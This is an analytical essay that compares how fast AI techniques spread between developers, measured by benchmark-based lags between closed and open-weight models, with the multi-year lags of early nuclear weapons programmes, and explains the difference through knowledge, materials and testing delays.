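# Why AI techniques spread in months when nuclear weapons took years

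## What a technology lag is and what sets its length

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union exploded its first four years later, on 29 August 1949 (National Security Archive, 2019). In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight AI models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

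The months AI techniques take to spread and the years nuclear weapons took are both technology lags. The leader is the developer that has a capability first, and the follower is a rival working to match it. Either can be a state or a company. "Lag" can refer to several different intervals, and a comparison between bombs and AI models is misleading if it mixes them.

### What a bomb and an AI model require

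A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei in a very fast chain reaction, which requires fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb uses, and a state has to separate it from the almost identical uranium-238. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* describes this enrichment as slow, very expensive and one of the central barriers to a bomb. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a state has to produce it from uranium in a reactor and then extract it from the used fuel in a chemical plant. Extraction is easier than enrichment because it separates two elements rather than two isotopes of one, but the fuel is so radioactive that the plant needs heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment.

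A bomb also needs a design that brings the material together quickly enough for the reaction to run before the device blows itself apart. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) judged that most states could draw up an early-generation design, and noted that several American college students had produced plausible ones from unclassified information. A weapon that an army would accept is harder and takes a technical team, special facilities and money. Even so, the Carnegie Endowment considered fissile material the major technical barrier. Finally, the developer has to test that the parts work singly and as a system, and the American, Soviet and British programmes all did so by exploding a complete device.

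A frontier AI model is one at or near the best level of its day. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, names compute, data and algorithms as the main inputs to such a model. Compute is the chips and machine time developers use to train, test and run models. Data is the text, code, images and other material that a model learns from. "Algorithms" here means techniques, which are methods or pieces of design know-how that make a product possible or better.

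Some of those techniques belong to pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. They include the model's architecture, ways of cleaning data and rules for how performance grows with scale. Other techniques belong to later training. The main one is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The score may come from people's judgements of the answers or from checking whether the final answer is right. Developers use the second method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1, in 2024.

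Techniques and compute can partly replace each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A better bomb design can use less fissile material, but no technique removes the need for it.

### Knowing how and having one

The knowledge lag is the time from a leader having a technique to a follower knowing enough to use it. The capability lag is the time from a leader having a working product to a follower having one as good. The capability lag can be far longer than the knowledge lag, and Britain's bomb is the clearest case.

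Britain sent 19 scientists to Los Alamos, the laboratory where the wartime American project designed its bombs. According to *The British Mission*, a history by Fakley, a scientific adviser at the British Ministry of Defence, most of them worked on bomb assembly and on implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives. One of them, James Tuck, proposed the explosive lenses that made the squeeze symmetrical. Six of the 19 became heads of joint groups. Britain's knowledge lag in weapon design was therefore close to zero. After the war the United States stopped sharing nuclear information, and the British scientists lost access even to their own reports, according to Piccolo (2023) in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*. They still remembered what they had learned, and William Penney, a member of the mission, went on to lead the British weapons programme.

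Britain nevertheless did not explode its first bomb until October 1952, more than seven years after the United States and three after the Soviet Union. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, dates the first British plans to produce plutonium to September 1945 and the secret decision to build a weapon to January 1947. The first British production reactor started up in October 1950, so about five of the seven years had passed before Britain began to make plutonium in quantity.

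Fakley notes that the Americans kept the British out of the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy. Britain had a short knowledge lag for the design and a longer one for the material. Learning took up only part of the seven years; a slow political decision and postwar poverty also contributed to the delay. The British case is good evidence of what design knowledge is worth without plutonium, but it doesn't show how well secrecy holds against a rival, because Britain learned as an ally inside the project.

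AI also has a delay between knowing how to build something and having it, but the delay is shorter. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a hypothetical follower that understands a closed model's innovations as soon as the model is released. The follower has no knowledge lag, but it still needs a new training run, which might take three months, while the leader moves on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. Someone who steals a finished model's parameters can run the model at once.

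Comparisons between AI's months and the bomb's years often mix two kinds of lag. The months are a knowledge lag, the time rivals took to pick up a technique. After OpenAI released o1, for instance, several developers had reasoning models of their own within months, which shows that they had learned the technique, whether or not their models were as good. The years are a capability lag, the time a state took to build and explode a weapon. In knowledge of the design, Britain was closer behind the leader than any AI company that had to work out o1 from the outside. The capability lags still differ greatly, four years against four months on the figures above, and that difference needs an explanation.

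Capability lags are hard to measure while the follower is still behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. Analysts can calculate it from past results, and most published figures report it. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will take to match the leader's best current model. In July 2026 scaling01 put the Chinese model Kimi K3 about five months behind by the first measure. By the second, the two Chinese developers in the comparison would need almost nine months from the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to match it. A leader that has just made a large jump can therefore be further ahead than the backward-looking gap suggests.

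Catch-up time is how long a leader could stop completely and still be ahead. It can exceed the lag because a follower learns partly from what the leader does, and has less and less to learn from a leader that has stopped. In an illustrative calibration in *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), a follower six months behind needs twelve months to draw level with a leader that has halted.

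### A simple model of the capability lag

Four intervals make up the capability lag in a simplified account:

L = S + max(K, M) + B

L is the capability lag. S is the delay before the follower starts in earnest, K is the time to learn how to make the product, M is the time to get the materials, and B is the time to build and test the product once the follower has the knowledge and materials. The formula uses the larger of K and M rather than their sum because the follower can do both jobs at once, with physicists working on the design while builders put up the reactors. The longer job lies on the critical path, the chain of necessary steps that determines when a project can finish.

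Secrecy lengthens only S and K. It lengthens S by keeping the follower unsure whether the technology is possible or worth the money. A public demonstration removes that doubt by providing an existence proof, the bare knowledge that something works. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would explode. Secrecy lengthens K by hiding the method, so the follower has to repeat experiments the leader has already done. A leader can also lengthen M by buying up uranium ore or restricting chip exports, but those measures deny materials and would work even if every method were public.

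The following numbers, in months, are invented. They show how the formula behaves and estimate nothing.

| Invented case | S | K | M | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 0 | 12 | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Bomb, with another year of secrecy about methods | 0 | 24 | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| AI model | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| AI model, with another month of secrecy about methods | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| AI model, follower waiting ten months for chips | 0 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 12 |

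The bomb-maker learns the method in a year and then waits two more years for its material. Another year of secrecy would halve that wait without delaying the first bomb. Secrecy would delay the bomb only if it stretched K beyond 36 months. The AI developer in the third row already has its chips and data (M = 0), so it can start the final build as soon as it learns the method. Each additional month of secrecy therefore delays it by a month.

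S is zero throughout because the leader has already shown its product to the world. For both technologies, each month added to S before that moment adds a month to L.

People who dealt with the first bomb argued, in effect, over whether K or M was longer. Brown describes a range of American opinion after 1945. At one end were people who believed that the United States alone held the secret of the bomb and should guard it at all costs. At the other were people who thought that no scientific secrets remained, only technical and industrial barriers. If the second group was right, a law against sharing the science could not delay other countries, because the science was no longer secret.

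In this model, an extra month of secrecy may lengthen the lag more for AI than it did for the bomb, because AI rivals have no long wait for materials that would delay them anyway. But that extra month is probably harder to get. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to protect. Some of the most important techniques are compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call, and outsiders can infer others from the way a product behaves. The lag a developer gains from an effort at secrecy equals the number of months the effort adds to K, multiplied by the share of those months that reaches L. That share is zero in the invented bomb case and one in the AI case, but for AI the effort may add few months to K.

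Whether secrecy matters depends heavily on M. In the last row of the table, the AI follower waits ten months for chips, so secrecy could add six months to K without changing the outcome, as with the bomb. Many real followers are short of compute. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. By contrast, a state that could buy or steal fissile material would have a small M, so secrecy about bomb design would matter.

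### Where the model fails

The formula's main weakness is that it treats K and M as independent, even though knowing the right route also shortens the search for materials. Several routes led to fissile material in the 1940s, including gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation for uranium, and reactors for plutonium. A follower that does not know which of them works at industrial scale must try more than one or risk losing years to a bad choice. After the war, Britain's scientists argued over whether to use uranium or plutonium, and those who had worked in America pressed for plutonium although they did not know how to design the reactors or extract the metal.

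Suppose the bomb-maker takes 12 of its 36 months for materials to find a workable production process and 24 to build the plant. Another year of secrecy about the weapon's design still adds nothing to the lag, but another year of secrecy about the production process raises the time for materials to 48 months and the whole lag from 42 months to 54. So even in this model, the claim that secrecy could not delay a nuclear follower is too strong. It holds for secrets about the weapon's design, as long as the material takes longer, but it can fail for secrets about making the material.

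In AI, better techniques reduce the compute that a follower must obtain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models came close to leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute, partly because of new techniques. More compute also speeds up learning, because developers find out what works by running experiments. Epoch AI reports that most compute spending at AI developers goes to experiments, and that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can copy from the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

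This second link can reverse the last row of the table. Suppose, in another invented example, that a follower needs 40 experiments to reconstruct a technique and has enough chips to run ten a month. Reconstruction takes four months. If the leader hides enough clues that the follower needs 60 experiments, it takes six. For a follower with half the chips, the same secrecy raises the time from eight months to twelve, a delay of four months instead of two. A chip shortage therefore makes secrecy about techniques more useful if it slows the follower's experiments, but less useful if it delays only the final training run.

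## How long the lags have been

The Soviet Union set up its full-scale bomb project five weeks after the first American test in July 1945, while France and China did not start theirs for more than nine years. A lag counted from that test therefore includes both the delay before a country started and the time it took to build a bomb. Only the building time is relevant to how hard a bomb is to copy.

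### The nuclear record

The five states that had exploded a fission bomb by 1964 all went on to build thermonuclear weapons, in which a fission bomb compresses and ignites a separate stage of fusion fuel. The thermonuclear dates below are for each state's first successful two-stage test. They exclude a Soviet device tested in August 1953, which burned some fusion fuel in a single stage, and a British attempt in May 1957, which fell well short of its intended yield.

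| Country | First fission test | Years after the US | Start of full-scale project | Years from start to test | First thermonuclear test | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | – | August 1942 | 2.9 | 1 November 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 4.1 | August 1945 | 4.0 | 22 November 1955 | 3.1 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 7.2 | January 1947 | 5.7 | 8 November 1957 | 5.0 |
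| France | 13 February 1960 | 14.6 | December 1954 | 5.1 | 24 August 1968 | 15.8 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 19.3 | January 1955 | 9.8 | 17 June 1967 | 14.6 |

Choosing the starting dates takes some judgement. President Roosevelt approved a large effort in October 1941, ten months before the US Army created its Manhattan District. Counted from Roosevelt's approval, the American project took 3.8 years. A small Soviet laboratory had worked on the bomb since 1943, with few people and very little uranium. France adopted a plan to produce plutonium in 1952, before its government had decided to build a weapon.

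The Soviet Union's lag almost equaled its build time. The bomb project took up 5.7 years of Britain's 7.2-year lag, 5.1 of France's 14.6, and 9.8 of China's 19.3. So the lag roughly equals the build time when the follower starts at once. A late start accounts for most of France's lag and about half of China's, which makes those lags poor evidence that the bomb was hard to copy or that American secrecy worked.

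None of the four followers built its first bomb faster than the United States had, although all of them knew that a bomb would work and the Soviet Union had a description of the American design from its spies. This is partly because the Americans spent wartime sums and pursued several routes to fissile material at once, while the Soviet Union was recovering from an invasion. The build times in the table combine the time spent learning how to build a bomb, getting materials and assembling the device, so they don't show which took longest.

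The time from a first fission bomb to a first thermonuclear one varied much more. It took the United States 7.3 years, France 8.5 and China 2.7, so China had a thermonuclear bomb before France despite testing its first fission bomb more than four years later. China's uranium enrichment plant was already running by then, whereas France's did not deliver highly enriched uranium until 1967.

### Weapons that took months and weapons that took decades

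Some weapons have spread within months. German troops released chlorine gas near Ypres on 22 April 1915, and British troops released their own at Loos on 25 September. Britain needed only five months because its firms already made chlorine as an industrial chemical. Mustard gas, also a chemical weapon, took 14 months. Germany first used it in July 1917, and the British soon identified it, but they had to work out how to produce it in quantity and did not fire shells they had made themselves until September 1918.

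Lags in the war in Ukraine have been closer to the chlorine case. During 2024 Russian forces began to use small attack drones steered through a long optical fibre, which radio jamming does not affect. Ukrainian makers were testing their own versions by the end of that year and supplied them in large numbers in 2025. The drone, the camera and the spool of fibre were all commercial goods.

Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, are at the other extreme. The American F-117 entered service in 1983, and the first stealth fighter from another country, China's J-20, followed in 2017. Secrecy about the physics cannot explain the 34-year gap, because the American designers relied on a theory of how radar waves scatter from edges that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in Moscow in 1962.

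Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons have so many interacting parts that most of the difficulty lies in making them work together. Experienced teams and organisations know how to do this, and stolen drawings do not convey that knowledge. They contrast the J-20 with the battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain commissioned in 1906 and which made existing battleships obsolete. Germany commissioned its first equivalent in 1909. It could do this quickly because its shipyards and steelworks already had most of the necessary skills.

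Two cases a century apart can't establish a general law, and China began from a much weaker aircraft industry than the United States had. But the argument shows that factors other than fissile material can make a weapon slow to copy. The argument also makes AI's short lags more surprising, because a frontier model is the work of a large, experienced team too and by the same reasoning should also be slow to copy.

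### How analysts turn test scores into months

A nuclear test shows on a specific date whether a bomb works. AI models have no equivalent event, so analysts start from scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. They use the scores to calculate the backward-looking gap, the time since a leader's model first did as well as the follower's. Nearly all the published figures treat closed models, available only through their developers' services, as the leaders and open-weight models as the followers, though a closed rival may match the leader sooner.

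Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it plotted the best scores of closed and open-weight models over time and measured how many months the open-weight models lagged behind. Since January 2023 the lag had averaged about three months, or 3.5 in the detailed calculation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. It varied widely over that period. The open-weight DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match OpenAI's GPT-4. In mid-2024 the lag briefly disappeared when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model.

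Epoch AI used a different method for the four-month figure of May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark scores. An open model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. The gap was six months under a stricter rule that required the open model's best estimate to be higher. The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the method changed and four months is well inside the earlier interval.

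One count measures the lag separately on each of 17 benchmarks instead of using a combined index. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Based on about 110 such intervals, open models in 2026 are an estimated four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

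Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another combined score, the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score and the day the open model's weights were released. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 95 days. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it was released in December, so by this measure it trailed the best Chinese open model by about three months.

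Differences in task length can also be converted into a lag in months. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) used METR's data to derive a lag of 4.4 months. Closed models' task length had been doubling every 5.5 months, so the best closed model could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one. Because the conversion depends on the growth rate, the same ratio would amount to a lag of only 2.4 months if closed models' task length doubled every three months.

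### Why the figures disagree

The choice of tests makes the largest difference to the estimated lag. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which it had fixed in advance and which included non-public tests, the model performed like GPT-5, then eight months old.

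CAISI's method treats models like students and benchmark tasks like exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p*ᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results, so an easy test on which every model does well adds little to the measured gap. It scales ability so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task about 12.5 times as high. Under the fitted model, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

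The two models were much closer on some well-known tests. They scored 90 and 96 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 44 and 78 per cent on PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs from one computer language to another. One likely reason is that developers of open models train more heavily towards public benchmarks, whether on purpose or because test questions end up in their training data. If so, the private tests better measure how the models would do on unfamiliar work.

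But private tests may also exaggerate the gap. To protect their questions, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. Some private questions have passed through closed developers' systems, which could raise those developers' scores.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and, by Raschka's count, 93 days behind on 3 December, though neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so figures taken on release days are lower than averages over every day of a period.

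The gap also depends on the skill, and cyberattack is the skill with the most evidence. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated corporate networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed.

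Later work did not show further narrowing. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put Zhipu AI's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed leaders on Epoch AI's cyber index. An earlier version of that index drew on about fifteen benchmarks, which Epoch AI says mostly measure how well a model can build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research found a similar lag of 5.7 months, based on the length of cyber tasks that models could complete.

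It is less clear whether cyber gaps are longer than general ones. CAISI (2026) found a shorter gap in cyber for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. The model's overall ability resembled that of a closed model from the previous December, while its cyber ability resembled that of one from February. But in a joint preliminary test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tasks, although Raschka put it only 95 days behind overall. Outside cyber, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a seven-month gap in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

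Most estimates for 2026 fall between two and ten months, and stricter or less familiar tests tend to give longer lags. Analysts disagree about whether the gap is growing. The threshold count shows it widening since January 2025, but in Mozilla's data the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models.

### Single products and techniques

Averages don't show how long it took to match any one advance, so the table below dates some individual cases. Most of the intervals are capability lags. The reasoning model appears twice, first with a knowledge lag and then with a capability lag.

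| What the leader showed | Leader | First open-weight match | Interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's general ability | GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 14 months | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4o's general ability | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 71 days | Raschka |
| A working reasoning model | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, 28 November 2024 | 77 days | Release dates |
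| o1-preview's general ability | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days | Raschka |
| GPT-5.2's general ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Building complete exploits unaided | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4 months | Fasano and colleagues, discussed below |

Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview was a small reasoning model and weaker than OpenAI's, but it shows that Chinese developers had the technique in some form within 11 weeks, partly because several groups were already pursuing similar ideas. They took another 53 days to release a model that scored as well as OpenAI's.

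People can disagree about when one model has matched another. Raschka's 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B are counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o. But the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, who compared models on the benchmarks in use at the time, concluded that open models did not equal GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, a lag of seven months.

The lag for exploit building is similarly ambiguous. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu AI had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, with the weights to follow two weeks later, and Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists the model among that month's open releases. At the end of September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3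 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models with this ability had arrived. That does not show that GLM-5.3 was as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview. Counting Barry's six to seven months back from GLM-5.3's release gives a date in January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

### What unreleased models hide

The nuclear dates mark when a device first worked, but the AI dates mark when a developer released a model, which may be months after it was finished. Epoch AI notes that leading developers sometimes hold models back for safety testing or commercial reasons, and its index excludes models without enough public benchmark results. A comparison limited to publicly available models leaves out releases like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected defenders of computer systems.

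OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023. DeepSeek-V2's lag is therefore 14 months counted from GPT-4's release, but 21 months counted from the end of its training. The true capability lag is those 21 months minus any time DeepSeek held its own finished model before releasing it.

Even after this correction, the AI lags are much shorter than the Soviet lag of 49 months in building the bomb. If every leader in 2026 held its models back for seven months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and the followers released theirs immediately, measured lags of two to ten months would become nine to 17 months.

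### How fast ordinary technology leaks

Most industrial technology also spreads within months or a few years. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon their rivals learned about new products and processes. The firms' answers showed that rivals generally knew of a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months and had detailed information about how it worked within about a year. Processes leaked more slowly than products.

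These are knowledge lags, so they should be compared with the 11 weeks Alibaba took to produce a reasoning model, not with the four months in Epoch AI's index. Eleven weeks is quick by the standards of Mansfield's firms, but it is the same kind of process. AI developers are commercial companies that sell a product and compete for staff, and their techniques leak as other companies' do.

By the same measure, the bomb's design did not stay secret unusually long either. Soviet intelligence had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by the autumn of 1945, a few months after the first test. The bomb was unusual in how long the Soviet Union then took to build its own.

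A four-year lag is not unusual in industry. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) studied 48 new products and found that competitors had imitated about 60 per cent of the successful patented ones within four years. But those imitators needed on average only about 70 per cent of the innovator's development time. The Soviets had the design of the American bomb and gave the work a priority that no company could give to copying a rival's product, yet their project took nearly 40 per cent longer than the American one, counted from the creation of the Manhattan District, and slightly longer if the American count starts in October 1941. Compared with ordinary industry, AI is a fast example of a familiar pattern, and the bomb is the more unusual case because knowing how to make it saved imitators so little time.

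## Materials and testing: fissile material and AI chips

The Soviet Union took four years to build its bomb and spent most of that time getting plutonium. The United States had earlier spent most of its bomb budget on making fissile material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the American total to the end of 1945 at about $1.9 billion in the dollars of the time. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where several plants enriched uranium, took 63 per cent, and Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium, took 21 per cent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4 per cent.

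Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, adds that nearly three quarters of the total seems to have gone on construction and other one-off costs rather than day-to-day running. Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was more an industrial project than a scientific one. German physicists were not very far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to a bomb because it never reached industrial production.

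Spending is a rougher guide to time than the project's dates, since a follower that knew which production method worked would not have had to pay for several at once. By May 1945 Los Alamos had the uranium bomb ready except for its uranium, the last of which arrived in late July, about two weeks before Hiroshima. The plutonium bomb's design took as long as its material, because the laboratory had to abandon its first, simpler design in 1944 and finished the replacement at about the time Hanford delivered enough plutonium. A follower that already had the design would still have had to make the plutonium.

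### The attempt to corner uranium

Every route to a first bomb began with uranium ore, so General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to control the world's supply. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves started a secret survey whose staff went through tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, to learn where the ore was. An Anglo-American body called the Combined Development Trust then bought what it could, to supply the Manhattan Project and to keep uranium from other countries, especially the Soviet Union.

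The effort looked successful at first. In a letter to the American secretary of war on 3 December, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) estimated that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the output of all countries then producing uranium. But the estimate left out countries that had not yet started serious mining, and the Soviet Union had hardly looked for uranium.

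Groves recognised some of the limits. The letter said that complete control of the world's uranium was impossible. It also said that Russian ore was far inferior to the Trust's and that the Soviet Union probably couldn't exploit it "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". The following month Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, to spare no expense. The letter listed China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa as places where prospectors might find new deposits. It did not mention eastern Germany, where the Soviet Union found large deposits in 1946.

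### How the Soviet Union got its plutonium

David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History) that the Soviet government did not know in August 1945 where its uranium would come from. It had some deposits in Central Asia, but *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) reports that the mines there had only 565 workers that April, and that donkeys and sometimes camels carried ore out of the Pamir Mountains.

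The Soviet Union got its first large stock of uranium from Germany. In 1945 a Soviet search party found uranium compounds that the German project had left unused, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. American troops had already removed about ten times as much from territory due to become part of the Soviet zone. After that the Soviet Union relied on new mines. By Shamberg's figures, Eastern Europe, including eastern Germany, supplied about three quarters of its uranium in 1947 and 1948. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked in the whole nuclear programme in 1951, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

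The table follows Shamberg's dates for the rest of the project.

| Date | Event | Months since Stalin's decree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin's decree makes the bomb a top priority | 0 |
| 25 December 1946 | The experimental reactor starts in Moscow | 16 |
| June 1948 | The first production reactor starts in the Urals | 34 |
| February 1949 | The separation plant delivers its first plutonium | 42 |
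| Early August 1949 | The plutonium parts for the bomb are ready | 47 |
| 29 August 1949 | The bomb explodes at Semipalatinsk | 48 |

Plutonium production was the bottleneck. The explosion came less than four weeks after the plutonium parts were completed, so the rest of the device and the test site must have been ready or nearly so by then. Within those 47 months, the uranium shortage first delayed the experimental reactor. The longest wait after that was the 18 months between the experimental reactor and the production reactor, although engineers had begun designing the production reactor before they finished the experimental one.

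Shamberg writes that the production reactor then broke down repeatedly and was shut down for major repairs from January to the end of March 1949. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the reactor had to close for a year. Shamberg's dates fit the rest of the record better, because the test came only 14 months after the reactor started. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947.

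The United States started its first experimental reactor, in Chicago, on 2 December 1942 and tested a plutonium bomb 31 months later. The Soviet Union took 32 months to get from its first reactor to its first bomb test, even though its spies had supplied a description of the American design before that reactor started. Having the design did not make the Soviet Union faster than the United States, although its poorer, war-damaged economy might have taken much longer without it.

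These dates fit the earlier formula for the capability lag, L = S + max(K, M) + B. The Soviet Union took about one month to start in earnest (S), about 47 months to get the material (M), and less than a month to then build and test the bomb (B). The 47 months include time Soviet engineers spent learning to build and run reactors and a separation plant, so secrecy about production methods could still delay the bomb, though secrecy about the weapon's design probably could not.

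The formula also helps to judge the Allied policy of denying uranium to the Soviet Union. If the captured German stock really saved a year on the experimental reactor, Allied troops might have delayed the Soviet test by up to a year by reaching it first. The delay would have been shorter if Soviet engineers had used the time to get ahead with the production reactor. Denying uranium could postpone a Soviet bomb only until the new mines were working.

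### Testing a bomb

A full nuclear test destroys the material it uses. According to Brookings, the United States had produced four devices by August 1945, and it used the first in the New Mexico test. When Los Alamos was planning that test, plutonium was so scarce that the laboratory ordered a huge steel vessel to hold the device, so that staff could recover the plutonium if the nuclear reaction failed. By July 1945 Hanford was making enough plutonium that the laboratory did not use the vessel. Los Alamos did not test the uranium bomb before Hiroshima, because the designers trusted its simpler mechanism and had no enriched uranium to spare.

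Nuclear tests also need a large empty area. The Soviet Union tested on the steppe of Kazakhstan and France in the Algerian Sahara. Britain had no suitable place at home. It asked to use an American site, got no firm answer, and eventually exploded its first bomb off the coast of Western Australia.

Other countries can detect a test. As Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, the United States had built a long-range detection system just in time to pick up the Soviet explosion of August 1949. Moscow said nothing until President Truman announced the test three weeks later, and without the system it might have stayed secret. Detection did not slow the Soviet Union, which already had its bomb, but it did stop South Africa from testing. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site that South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari, and diplomatic pressure made the government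 abandon it. South Africa still built six bombs of a simple type without testing any, so a test is not strictly necessary.

Testing added less than a month to the lag for the first Soviet bomb, but it slowed later learning much more. Although designers could fire explosives around ordinary metal as often as they liked, only a nuclear explosion would show whether a whole device worked. The Soviet Union did not carry out its second nuclear test until September 1951, two years after the first.

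### Testing an AI technique

An AI developer can often test an idea within days. Suppose a developer suspects that a change in training has made a rival's model better at mathematics. The developer can train two small models, identical except for that change, and compare their scores on the same benchmark. If the change helps, the developer repeats the comparison with larger models and uses the trend to predict the effect at full size. A failed trial uses some computing time, but the same chips can start on the next trial immediately.

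Testing an AI technique can be very cheap once someone has the idea. In January 2025, four days after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that it had reproduced part of the result in a small model that solved number puzzles, using less than $30 of computing time. The group did not have to discover the method, because DeepSeek had published it.

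Small trials can mislead because some techniques help only above a certain model size, while others help small models but stop helping as the models grow. A follower therefore has to run some large experiments before committing to a full training run. Even so, these delays are short compared with the two years between the first two Soviet tests.

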